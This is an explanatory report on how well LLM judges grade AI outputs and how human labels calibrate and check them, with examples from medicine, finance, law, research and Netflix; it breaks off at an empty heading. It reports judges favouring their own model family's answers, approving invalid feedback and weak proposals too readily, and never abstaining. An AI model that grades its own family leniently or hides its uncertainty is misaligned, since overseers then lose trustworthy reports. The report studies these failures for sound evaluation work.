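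In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two judges graded simulated customer-service conversations. Two human annotators independently agreed that an agent had committed to something prematurely in 10 cases. Both judges passed all 10, although the benchmark's own scoring failed them all. In a further test, giving a stronger judge the policy document made it stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

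A developer can test the assumption on the calibration set by comparing how often the judge agrees with people to how often the model is right. In the 400-label example, these rates are 90.5% and 87.5%, so the judge makes 0.76 times as many mistakes as the model. This raises the theoretical limit to about 2.6, but the actual factor is only 1.67 because the judge's mistakes don't follow the most favourable pattern.

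Any advantage also shrinks as the evaluated model improves. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 98%. If the model is 90% accurate, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 5.2. If the model is 99% accurate, the judge makes twice as many mistakes as the model, and the factor falls to 1.5.

### When a calibrated judge beats human labels alone

A developer with a fixed number of human labels can use them to measure accuracy directly, or to calibrate a judge for the Rogan-Gladen correction and then have the judge grade an unlimited test set. Lee and colleagues work out when the second option gives the more precise estimate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

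If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge cannot win at any level of model accuracy unless both are at least 85.4%. When both are 90%, it wins for models that are between 17% and 83% accurate, and when both are 95%, for those between 6% and 94%. To win on a model that is 99% accurate, the judge must be right slightly more than 99% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, so meeting the condition depends on the task as well as the judge.

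With large random samples, Lee and colleagues' condition is equivalent to ρ² being at least one half, the same threshold as in Dorner and colleagues' theorem. A judge no better than the evaluated model therefore can't come out ahead in this comparison.

If a developer uses 100 random human labels only to calibrate the Rogan-Gladen correction, the result is as precise as using 100 × ρ² / (1 − ρ²) labels directly. With PPI++, the same 100 labels give the precision of 100 / (1 − ρ²) labels used directly. This is always 100 more, because PPI++ also uses the labels as direct evidence of the model's accuracy. A judge that fails Lee and colleagues' test can therefore still save some labelling if the developer uses PPI++.

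### Other ways round the limit

The theorem assumes that the developer picks outputs to label at random from the whole set. Stratified sampling instead divides the outputs into groups, such as school subjects, and estimates accuracy within each. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some groups, and the factor could exceed 2 in those groups.

Dorner and colleagues tested this with the 57 MMLU subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects for Claude and in one for Llama 3.1 405B. Stratified sampling can make an estimate more precise even without a judge, but it rarely made the judge much more useful. Li also tried labelling more of the tasks on which a judge gave the two versions different verdicts. For the software agents, this produced an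 interval of 15.0 points, slightly wider than the 14.2 points from random labels and PPI++.

Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass or fail verdict can also help. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proves that making a judge's scores coarser discards useful information. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the factor rose for every model they evaluated. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for models close to or above the judge's level. But in Li's study, individual judges' stated probabilities weren't consistently more useful than their verdicts.

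The remaining assumption is that the estimate is unbiased. Allowing a small bias that disappears in large samples doesn't help, since Chen and colleagues found the same limit for a broad class of methods that includes such estimates. To do better, a developer has to assume something about the judge or the data, such as the plausible range for error rates in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, described in the previous section.

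Under stronger assumptions, a developer can rank models without human labels. Vossler and colleagues prove that this works for pass-or-fail scores, given enough data, if the judge has the same error rates on every model and is more likely to pass correct outputs than faulty ones. The judge's scores then shrink the differences between models but keep their order. The developer still can't tell from these scores how accurate any of the models is.

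The proof fails for scales with three or more levels, because different patterns of judge error can produce the same scores but imply different rankings. Even with pass-or-fail scores, the assumption of equal error rates is hard to meet. It did not hold for Li's coding judges or for the biology test in the previous section.

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) combines judge comparisons with some human ones. Its theory gives conditions under which more judge comparisons keep improving precision, but the human comparisons still determine the leading term of the limit.

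## Accuracy claims in medicine, science and other expert fields

Expert labels are expensive, so developers in medicine, law, finance and science have the most to gain from using an LLM judge to grade answers. Their accuracy claims are also the hardest to support, because the judge may miss errors that take expert knowledge to recognise, and the most harmful errors may be so rare that they hardly change the average score.

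Early LLM judges agreed less with specialists than with ordinary users. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had dietitians and clinical psychologists choose the better of two answers to questions from their own fields. An LLM judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Newer judges can do much better, especially when they have a correct answer to compare with.

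### Rare errors and unequal harm

An accuracy figure counts every fault equally. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions about medicines. In 300 answers it leaves out useful advice, and in 10 it recommends a dangerous dose. The judge notices most of the omissions but doesn't know enough pharmacology to recognise most of the wrong doses:

| Fault | Number | Judge catches | Judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|
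| Leaves out useful advice | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| All faults | 310 | 288 | 22 |

The judge catches 93% of the faults, but if one dangerous dose does as much harm as 100 omissions, those faults account for only 45% of the harm.

A system can also become more harmful while its average accuracy improves. Suppose a new version makes 100 fewer omissions but recommends a dangerous dose 10 more times. Its accuracy rises from 96.9% to 97.8%, while the total harm rises by 69%. Correcting the judge's score with human labels would give the right accuracy figure, but the new version would still score higher.

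Developers therefore need a separate error rate for each serious kind of fault, and measuring these rates takes many more labels. A random sample of 400 answers from the first version would contain no dangerous dose about two thirds of the time. To be 95% confident that dangerous doses occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, experts would have to read about 3,000 answers and find none.

The costs also determine which answers an expert should check. A check that would catch the error is worthwhile if:

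chance of a serious error × cost of missing it > cost of the check

If missing a dangerous dose is 2,000 times as bad as having a pharmacist check an answer, any answer with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a dangerous dose is worth checking. The answers this judge passes still have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of containing one, so a pharmacist should check them too.

Averaging scores across qualities can hide a failure on one of them. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on financial systems, points out that a system can do well on tone and fluency while failing on privacy or company policy. It recommends using judge scores as diagnostic evidence about each quality, and having specialists check the scores periodically in high-risk uses.

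### What a reference answer changes

With a reference answer, a judge mainly has to compare two texts instead of recalling or working out the correct answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, each of which took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. The financial professionals graded the answers to their own questions.

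Five of the models then acted as judges. Since each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could check whether it graded worse on those it had got wrong. These are GPT-4o's kappas (agreement with the experts beyond chance) when it graded one answer at a time:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
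| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

On the questions it had got wrong, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance when it had no expert's answer, but closely when it had one. The other four judges showed the same pattern, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.18 on the questions they had got wrong without a reference answer and 0.56 to 0.69 with an expert's. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

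In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded mathematics better when it was given a solution it had worked out separately. This doesn't help when the judge's own solution is wrong, as the finance results show. GPT-4o and the other judges date from 2024, and newer models could answer more of these questions correctly. But the questions a newer judge still gets wrong are likely to be hard for the evaluated model too, so the judge would be least reliable on the questions where the model makes the most errors.

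A judge can do worse with a wrong reference than with no reference. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 without references, and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error. Such errors also occur in practice. The researchers reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

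Experts don't have to write every reference themselves. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people gave a kappa of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for expert-written ones. However, Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge favours its own outputs more when it uses its own answers as references.

A rubric can also supply missing knowledge. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a judge's grades had a correlation of 0.20 with those of finance experts when the judge had only a general prompt written by someone with no financial expertise. The correlation rose to 0.63 when the judge received a structured rubric.

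Even with a correct reference answer, an LLM judge must decide how complete a response has to be. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was given the correct answer to every question. On 330 answers, it agreed with a human grader 84% of the time when "incomplete" counted as a match with "correct", but only 69% under a stricter rule.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, a judge and human graders both had the official answers. They agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but nearly all the disagreements were in the same direction:

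| | Humans pass | Humans fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge fails | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The human graders passed 72.0% of the answers and the judge passed 62.1%, so the judge's accuracy figure was about 10 points too low. The judge often failed answers that were factually consistent with the official answer but less specific.

The official answers also made human grading easier. Two of the paper's authors graded independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and according to the paper, reliable grading was possible without specialised legal expertise. A developer can therefore have experts prepare reference answers and less specialised people do some of the labelling. This works only for questions prepared in advance, not for new questions from users.

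### Matching physicians' agreement but not their caution

Medicine provides some of the best evidence for judges that have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MedQADE from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for exams. Each of its 3,800 questions is a sentence with a missing word or short term. Five models filled in the gaps, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. Both groups could see the flashcard's own answer.

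All ten physicians graded the same 200 questions. The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each judge with the majority of all ten. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had 0.694 (95% interval 0.619 to 0.754), and GPT-5.4 Mini was second at 0.616. The comparison may slightly understate how well these two judges did, because they graded every answer, while a physician's kappa leaves out any answers that physician abstained on.

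The physicians abstained more often on harder questions. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers in the easiest group of questions and 13.7% in the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained on any of the 19,000 answers. Two small models abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, but they were the least accurate judges and showed little sign of abstaining more as the questions got harder.

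When a physician abstains, a colleague with the right expertise can grade the answer. A judge that never abstains doesn't flag any answers for someone else to grade, so its mistakes look the same as its correct verdicts. The study doesn't show that more abstentions would have helped, since that depends on whether the judge abstains on answers it would otherwise get wrong. A developer can test this by comparing how often the judge would have been wrong on the answers it declines to grade with how often it is wrong on the rest.

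MedQADE also shows that a judge can agree well with physicians overall and still favour some models. Five models both answered questions and judged answers, and four of them rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The two best models were 66.0% and 56.6% accurate by the physicians' labels, so a bias of this size could almost eliminate the gap between them or more than double it.

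The task was relatively easy for a judge because the answers were short and the judge could see a reference. Longer clinical advice can contain several claims, and its safety may depend on a patient's other illnesses and medicines. Philipp and colleagues therefore say that their results don't establish clinical safety. The accuracies also don't represent performance on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose many questions that they expected to produce wrong answers or unusual wording.

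### How healthcare studies check their judges

Many healthcare studies do much less to check their judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and found that only 13 tested the judge for any kind of bias. Three tested for order bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias. One checked whether the judge treated demographic groups differently. None tested whether the judge's scores reflected the severity of an error, which matters for errors like the dangerous doses in the earlier example.

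By a separate count, 13 studies used no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Three experts are enough to catch obvious problems with a judge, but three physicians are unlikely to cover every specialty a general medical system has to handle.

The review also found that 36 of the 49 studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of these used no other family. If the evaluated model belongs to the same family, it may have learned the same mistakes as the judge. For example, if both learned a treatment guideline that has since changed, the evaluated model could recommend the old treatment and the judge could approve it.

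An up-to-date reference answer or a physician who knows the new guideline could reveal the mistake. A physician can catch it only if the sample includes a question on that treatment, which is another reason to choose some test items by subject rather than all at random. Developers have to keep these extra items separate when they estimate overall accuracy.

The judges' agreement with people also depended on the task, ranging from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges combine different measures of agreement, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Physicians often disagreed with one another on the same complex reasoning tasks, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that the judges were poor. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, agreement was 0.47 between a panel of judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians.

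### Grading specialised scientific answers

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that difficult scientific answers do not need an elaborate judging system. They tested five ways of instructing a judge on four sets of responses that experts had graded. Two sets covered biology, one with long written answers and one with tasks for AI agents. The other two covered argumentative essays and attempts to make models produce harmful content.

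Using a single rubric worked best. Compared with the researchers' baseline judges, it reduced the average distance between the judge's grades and the experts' by 9 to 25 percentage points of the grading scale (0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10). Splitting the rubric into separate criteria, having a model rewrite it, or optimising the prompt automatically often made the grades worse.

That last result seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to use a separate judge for each aspect of quality, but the two methods have different purposes. Separate judges help a developer see which fault an output contains, while the RAND study measured how closely one overall grade matched an expert's. A developer might reasonably use separate judges during development and a single rubric to estimate the final grade.

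In several cases, the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues describe the comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. It supports replacing non-expert graders on similar tasks but doesn't show that a judge can replace a biologist. The report advises developers to check their judges against specialists before using them.

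### The right ranking with the wrong scores

Business decisions rarely have a single correct answer, so graders can't always rely on a reference answer. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Sovrano AI had 47 experts write 413 tasks based on real cases in finance, marketing, business and product management. Each task had a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good response should do. Two experts graded each response from six models without knowing which model had written it. They applied the checklist and scored five qualities, such as reasoning, from 1 to 5. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

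The researchers then had one LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade the same responses:

| Model | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, judge | Average score, experts | Average score, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 61.9% | 61.0% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 51.1% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 47.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 39.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 34.5% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
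| Mistral Large | 37.8% | 27.2% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts on both measures, but it overstated the differences between them. The gap between the best and worst models on the checklist was 24 points according to the experts and 34 according to the judge. The judge's checklist figure nearly matched the experts' for Fable 5 but was 10.6 points too low for Mistral Large. A developer who had checked the judge only on Fable 5 could have published a misleading figure for a weaker model.

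The judge's rankings of the responses to each task agreed more with an individual expert's rankings than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.34 and 0.43 for two experts, depending on the grading method, and between 0.47 and 0.51 for the judge and an expert.

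Arnal and colleagues dismiss the judge's higher agreement as a side effect of its more widely spread scores. That explanation isn't fully convincing, because tau depends only on the order of the responses, which stretching the scores doesn't change. The judge may instead have ranked the responses more consistently than individual experts did, but its average scores were wrong either way.

Experts' average judgments can be useful even when the experts disagree. About 150 tasks were enough to rank the six models reliably, because the differences between experts partly cancelled out. The comparison between models and people is less certain. Experts judged that their colleagues' answers solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 tasks, while Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the full set. But the people who wrote the experts' answers had also written the checklists and revised the tasks until another model did poorly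 on them.

### Judging research before anyone knows the result

Research proposals are harder still to judge, because nobody yet knows how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

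The discussion mattered because researchers often disagreed at first, with an estimated agreement of only 53%. Afterwards, estimated agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The benchmark kept only confident preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised estimated agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs.

In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would average 50% and usually score between 40% and 60% on that many pairs, so even the best result is only weak evidence of research judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues warn that 92 pairs are too few to tell much about which models are better.

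The results could partly reflect the test. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models may have focused too much on how directly each one answered it. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels record researchers' preferences, so a model could disagree with them and still be right about which project would succeed.

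Judges can also rate weak research ideas far too highly. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, correctly identified all the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the weak ones. A more aggressive prompt made it a more useful filter, raising the share of weak proposals it identified to 55.6% but lowering the share of sound ones to 74.4%.

### Headline scores from judges and from experts

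Judge-graded results in expert fields can be credible. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), three finance experts regraded a tenth of the open-ended answers, and their average kappa with the LLM judges was 0.74. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which used questions about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the judge on all 50 sampled decisions. If the sample was random, the true rate of agreement across all the judge's decisions was probably at least 93%.

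Such results don't hold for every task in the same field. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes three models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Another model graded their work, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known case of a developer publishing judge-graded scores as the main result in an expert field. OpenAI first checked the judge against physicians, 262 of whom took part in the project. According to the healthcare review, agreement measured by macro F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight, ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the judge and physicians and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence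 for using it to compare models on HealthBench's conversations. The scores don't show how often a model gives dangerous advice, because averaging over many criteria can hide rare errors.

OpenAI's headline results for GDPval, its test of professional work from many occupations, come instead from experts who compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, but doesn't use it for the headline results. This approach is slower because every new model needs another round of expert comparisons, whereas a judge can apply HealthBench's rubrics in a few hours.

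## Combining judges with human review, from first prototype to release

A developer can use an LLM judge throughout development and still base the final accuracy claim on human labels. Experts first label some outputs and give their reasons. The developer tunes the judge on part of these labels and tests it on the rest. As the system improves, the judge grades every output, and people read those it flags, those it grades with low confidence and a random sample of those it passes. Before release, experts label a new random sample of the finished system's outputs, and the developer uses those labels to estimate the system's accuracy.

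### Labels with reasons

Once a first reading has shown which failures occur, someone has to decide what counts as a pass. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on hamel.dev, advises developers to leave this decision to one "principal domain expert", such as a psychologist for a mental-health assistant. The expert passes or fails each output and writes a critique. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant cancels a user's flight as requested. The expert passes the reply but notes that the assistant should have asked for confirmation first, which the developer couldn't have learned from a score of 4 out of 5.

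The guide recommends starting with about 30 examples and adding more until no new kinds of failure appear. Developers should fix the obvious faults the expert has found before building the judge, since they don't need a judge to find them. Critiques should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, because some will be used as examples in the judge's prompt.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, instead calls three or more experts the gold standard and warns that a judge tuned on one person's labels will inherit that person's biases. In its example, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours. If the experts don't settle this, the judge receives conflicting labels. The guide therefore has the experts write the rubric together and revise it until their kappa reaches 0.61. Their majority verdict then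 becomes the label.

It is reasonable to have one expert label the outputs for a prototype, where speed matters most. To check that the rubric is stable, that expert can relabel a random tenth of the outputs a week later without seeing the earlier labels. This won't reveal a mistake the expert makes every time, so labels that support a release claim need at least two people.

### Tuning labels and unseen labels

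The developer splits the experts' labels at random before tuning the judge and uses one part for this. They run the judge on that part, read its explanations wherever its verdicts differ from the experts' labels, revise the rubric and repeat until the judge meets a target.

The developer should choose the target in advance. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* gives 85% raw agreement as an example. *Build an expert judge* replaces this with separate targets for the share of flags that are correct and the share of faults caught. It aims to catch every toxic slogan, even if the judge raises more false flags. For slogans that don't suit a brand, it treats missed faults and false flags as equally serious.

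Reaching the target on the tuning labels is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because the developer revised the judge until it did well on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt on 40 outputs, and each version would agree with the experts on 80% of new outputs. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the highest-scoring version will agree with the experts on about 91% of the 40 outputs on average. Real versions share many mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but the developer can measure it only with labels that weren't used for tuning.

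Google's guides reserve 15 to 20 unseen outputs for this final test. That is enough to reveal severe overfitting, but too few to measure precisely how good the judge is. If the judge agrees with the experts on 17 of 20 outputs, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 64% to 95%. A judge that catches all 20 of 20 faulty outputs could still be missing one fault in six. If it catches 45 of 50, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

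The guides also recommend resampling the labelled outputs at random, with repeats, and checking how much the score varies. This shows how uncertain the score is, but it can't reveal overfitting to the labelled outputs because it adds no new ones. *Build an expert judge* therefore goes too far in describing resampling as mathematical proof that a high score isn't luck.

### Why people have to read some of the passes

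Reading only the flagged outputs can't reveal how many faults the judge missed. The judge in the first section's example flagged 585 of 10,000 outputs, and 90 of those flags were real. People who read every flag would see exactly the same thing whether the judge had missed 10 faults or 500:

| | 10 faults missed | 500 faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 585 | 585 |
| Real faults among the flags | 90 | 90 |
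| Faults among the 9,415 passes | 10 | 500 |
| Share of all faults that the judge caught | 90% | 15% |
| True fault rate | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Faults expected in 300 random passes | 0.3 | 16 |

A random sample of 300 passes would easily distinguish these two cases, but it couldn't show that the judge catches nearly every fault. If people found no faults in the 300, then at 95% confidence there could still be up to about 90 among all the passes, as many as the judge caught. To show that the judge had caught at least 90% of the faults, people would have to read well over 2,000 passes without finding a fault.

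The sample has to be random. An expert who picks suspicious passes may find more faults, but the developer can't use the result to estimate how many remain.

Reviewing the outputs a judge passes is especially important because judges can approve too readily. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a test of 14 models that checked whether feedback was valid. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but accepted invalid feedback too often. A model's chatbot ranking didn't predict how well it rejected invalid feedback, so even a highly ranked judge's passes need checking.

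People should also read outputs where the judge's verdict is uncertain, such as when it changes between runs or a second judge disagrees. These outputs often reveal an unclear rubric. Reading them doesn't replace reading the random passes, since a judge can be confidently wrong. When people find a fault the judge missed, the developer can add it to the tuning labels and revise the rubric.

### What 300 fresh labels can support

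To measure final accuracy for release, the developer stops changing the system, draws a random sample of outputs that represents expected use, and has experts label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Earlier labels shouldn't be reused for this, because the developer has already changed the system in response to them.

Suppose the experts label 300 outputs and find 3 faults. The measured accuracy is 99.0%, with a 95% interval from 97.1% to 99.8%. The developer can report these figures but can't claim that the system is at least 99% accurate. Even finding no faults in 300 outputs would only just support that claim. If 1% of the labelled outputs were faulty, the developer would need about 800 labels to support a claim of at least 98%.

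Adding the example judge's verdicts would make the estimate from the 300 human labels only about as precise as one from 345, so the human labels alone give the simplest and safest figure.

A developer who keeps retesting can eventually pass by luck. Suppose a company will release a system only if experts find at most 3 faults in 300 outputs. A system with a true fault rate of 2.5% has about a 6% chance of passing. If the developer makes changes that don't help and tries again with 300 new outputs each time, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 25%. The developer should report failed attempts along with the successful one. Reusing the same 300 outputs would be worse, because the developer could fix the faults the experts had found without improving the system elsewhere.

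Here is the expert time for the whole arrangement, assuming that a label with a written reason takes five minutes and a simple verdict takes two:

| Use of expert time | Outputs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with reasons, for tuning and testing the judge | 200 | 16.7 |
| Flagged outputs | 585 | 19.5 |
| Random passes | 300 | 10.0 |
| Fresh labels for the release claim | 300 | 10.0 |
| Total | 1,385 | 56.2 |

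Reading all 10,000 outputs would take 333 hours. Nearly all the time saved comes from using the judge to find faults, since labeling outputs for the release measurement would take about as long without it. The total covers one round with one expert, and each further round of changes adds more flagged and passed outputs to read.

Costs rise quickly when several experts label each output. For a Netflix judge that grades synopses, sysdesign-wiki describes a process in which several writers scored each synopsis, a language model combined their scores into one label, and writers reviewed the cases with substantial disagreement. This process produced about 600 labelled synopses.

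### Netflix's weekly human checks

Netflix has described a judge for another product in unusual detail, first in a research paper and then on its technology blog in October 2026. The judge checks one-sentence explanations of why a member might like a title, for example because it resembles a romance the member has already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on the judge into four stages called birth, training, deployment and monitoring.

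At the birth stage, Netflix's writing experts defined the criteria and wrote guidelines for trained raters. The first set of labels covered about 900 explanations, and every "fail" came with a written reason. About 54% of the explanations failed, a much higher share than in ordinary output, so the developers had enough faulty examples to learn from.

In training, Netflix tuned a separate judge for each of three essential criteria by rewriting its rubric, leaving the model unchanged. A language model revised the rubric when the judge gave the wrong verdict, or when it correctly failed an explanation but for a different reason from the human rater's. A second language model compared the two reasons, and it agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs.

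Netflix also tried tuning on verdicts alone. For one criterion, this made the judge much worse at catching bad explanations in every round, so the procedure kept essentially the original rubric. Tuning on the experts' reasons as well improved the judge on that criterion. For another criterion, the original rubric was already so good that the two methods gave similar results. Asking experts for reasons takes more of their time but can produce a better judge.

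In deployment, the judge either passes an explanation or returns it to the writing model with a reason, which the model uses to revise its text. After three failed retries, Netflix drops the explanation, since a missing explanation does less harm than a misleading one. More than 75% of explanations passed within this limit.

In Netflix's monitoring, at least three people regrade about 300 explanations every week. The sample includes explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, so it can reveal faults the judge missed as well as false flags. It oversamples new titles, where problems are most likely. This makes it good for checking the judge, but Netflix would have to reweight it to estimate the overall fault rate.

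Kong and colleagues compare the judge and each rater with the raters' majority verdict. The judge has to satisfy this condition on every measure:

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × raters' standard deviation

Suppose three raters correctly reject 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must reject at least 80%, which is two standard deviations below the average. This threshold falls when raters disagree more, so the judge isn't penalized for a week of difficult cases. But it can fall too far. If the raters reject 95%, 80% and 65%, a judge that misses half of the bad explanations would pass. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent this.

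If the judge falls below the standard, Netflix tunes the rubric again on the enlarged set of labels. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back. The judge met the standard in every week of a five-week test, so this repair process has never run on the live service.

The weekly reading also revealed problems that the agreement figures didn't. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every essential criterion but were confusing. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, adds that an explanation could satisfy a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "thrilling". When a problem recurs, experts revise the guidelines, which changes both the raters' instructions and the judge's rubric.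 This keeps the two consistent and lets Netflix correct faults in the standard itself.

The five-week test covered tens of millions of members. Those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play, than those who saw none. These results support showing the explanations, but they don't measure how much the judge contributed, because no group saw explanations that the judge hadn't checked.

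### When the judge model changes

A test of a judge applies only to the model version and prompt that the developer tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models on the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, although developers often expect newer judges to be stricter. More seriously, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only those might have missed the problem. Between the two Mistral versions, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed.

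Updates to commercial models can also make a judge better or worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models used to score essays. All five changed how severely the models scored, and four clearly changed the judge's agreement, measured by weighted kappa. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4 was updated to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by a larger amount with Sonnet 4.6.

If switching judges moves all scores by a similar amount, the developer can adjust them. If it changes the order of the scores, no adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, so the developer has to regrade the old outputs. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score isn't usable until the developer fixes it. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 test calls on a fixed set of outputs before switching, which is enough to tell these cases apart.

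The fixed set should include ordinary outputs from the developer's own product. On a specially constructed set, Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations, but on ordinary proposals the difference was 0.11 and could have been zero. Mistral-Small 3.2 had a problem grading proposals that it did not have with code reviews. If the developer uses the judge's error rates to correct an accuracy figure, those rates also need to be estimated again for the new version of the judge.

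Sometimes the vendor changes the model without an announcement, and the developer sees only that scores have fallen. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the system or the judge is responsible. The developer keeps a fixed set of outputs with human labels and has the current judge regrade some of them continually. Neither the outputs nor the labels change, so only a change in the judge can consistently move its scores away from the labels. In 60 simulated monitoring runs that switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the system. When a stricter prompt caused the change, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

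A standard statistical test is unsuitable for frequent checks, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has another chance to raise a false alarm each time the developer runs it. In Li's experiments, repeating such a test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. The proposed method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, and it raises an alarm if the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every result.

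Netflix's fresh weekly samples also show how the judge handles new kinds of output, which a fixed set can't show. But if agreement drops on the fresh samples, the cause could be either a changed judge or harder explanations. A developer who monitors a live product for a long time needs both fresh samples and a fixed set.

### Reviewers who defer to the judge

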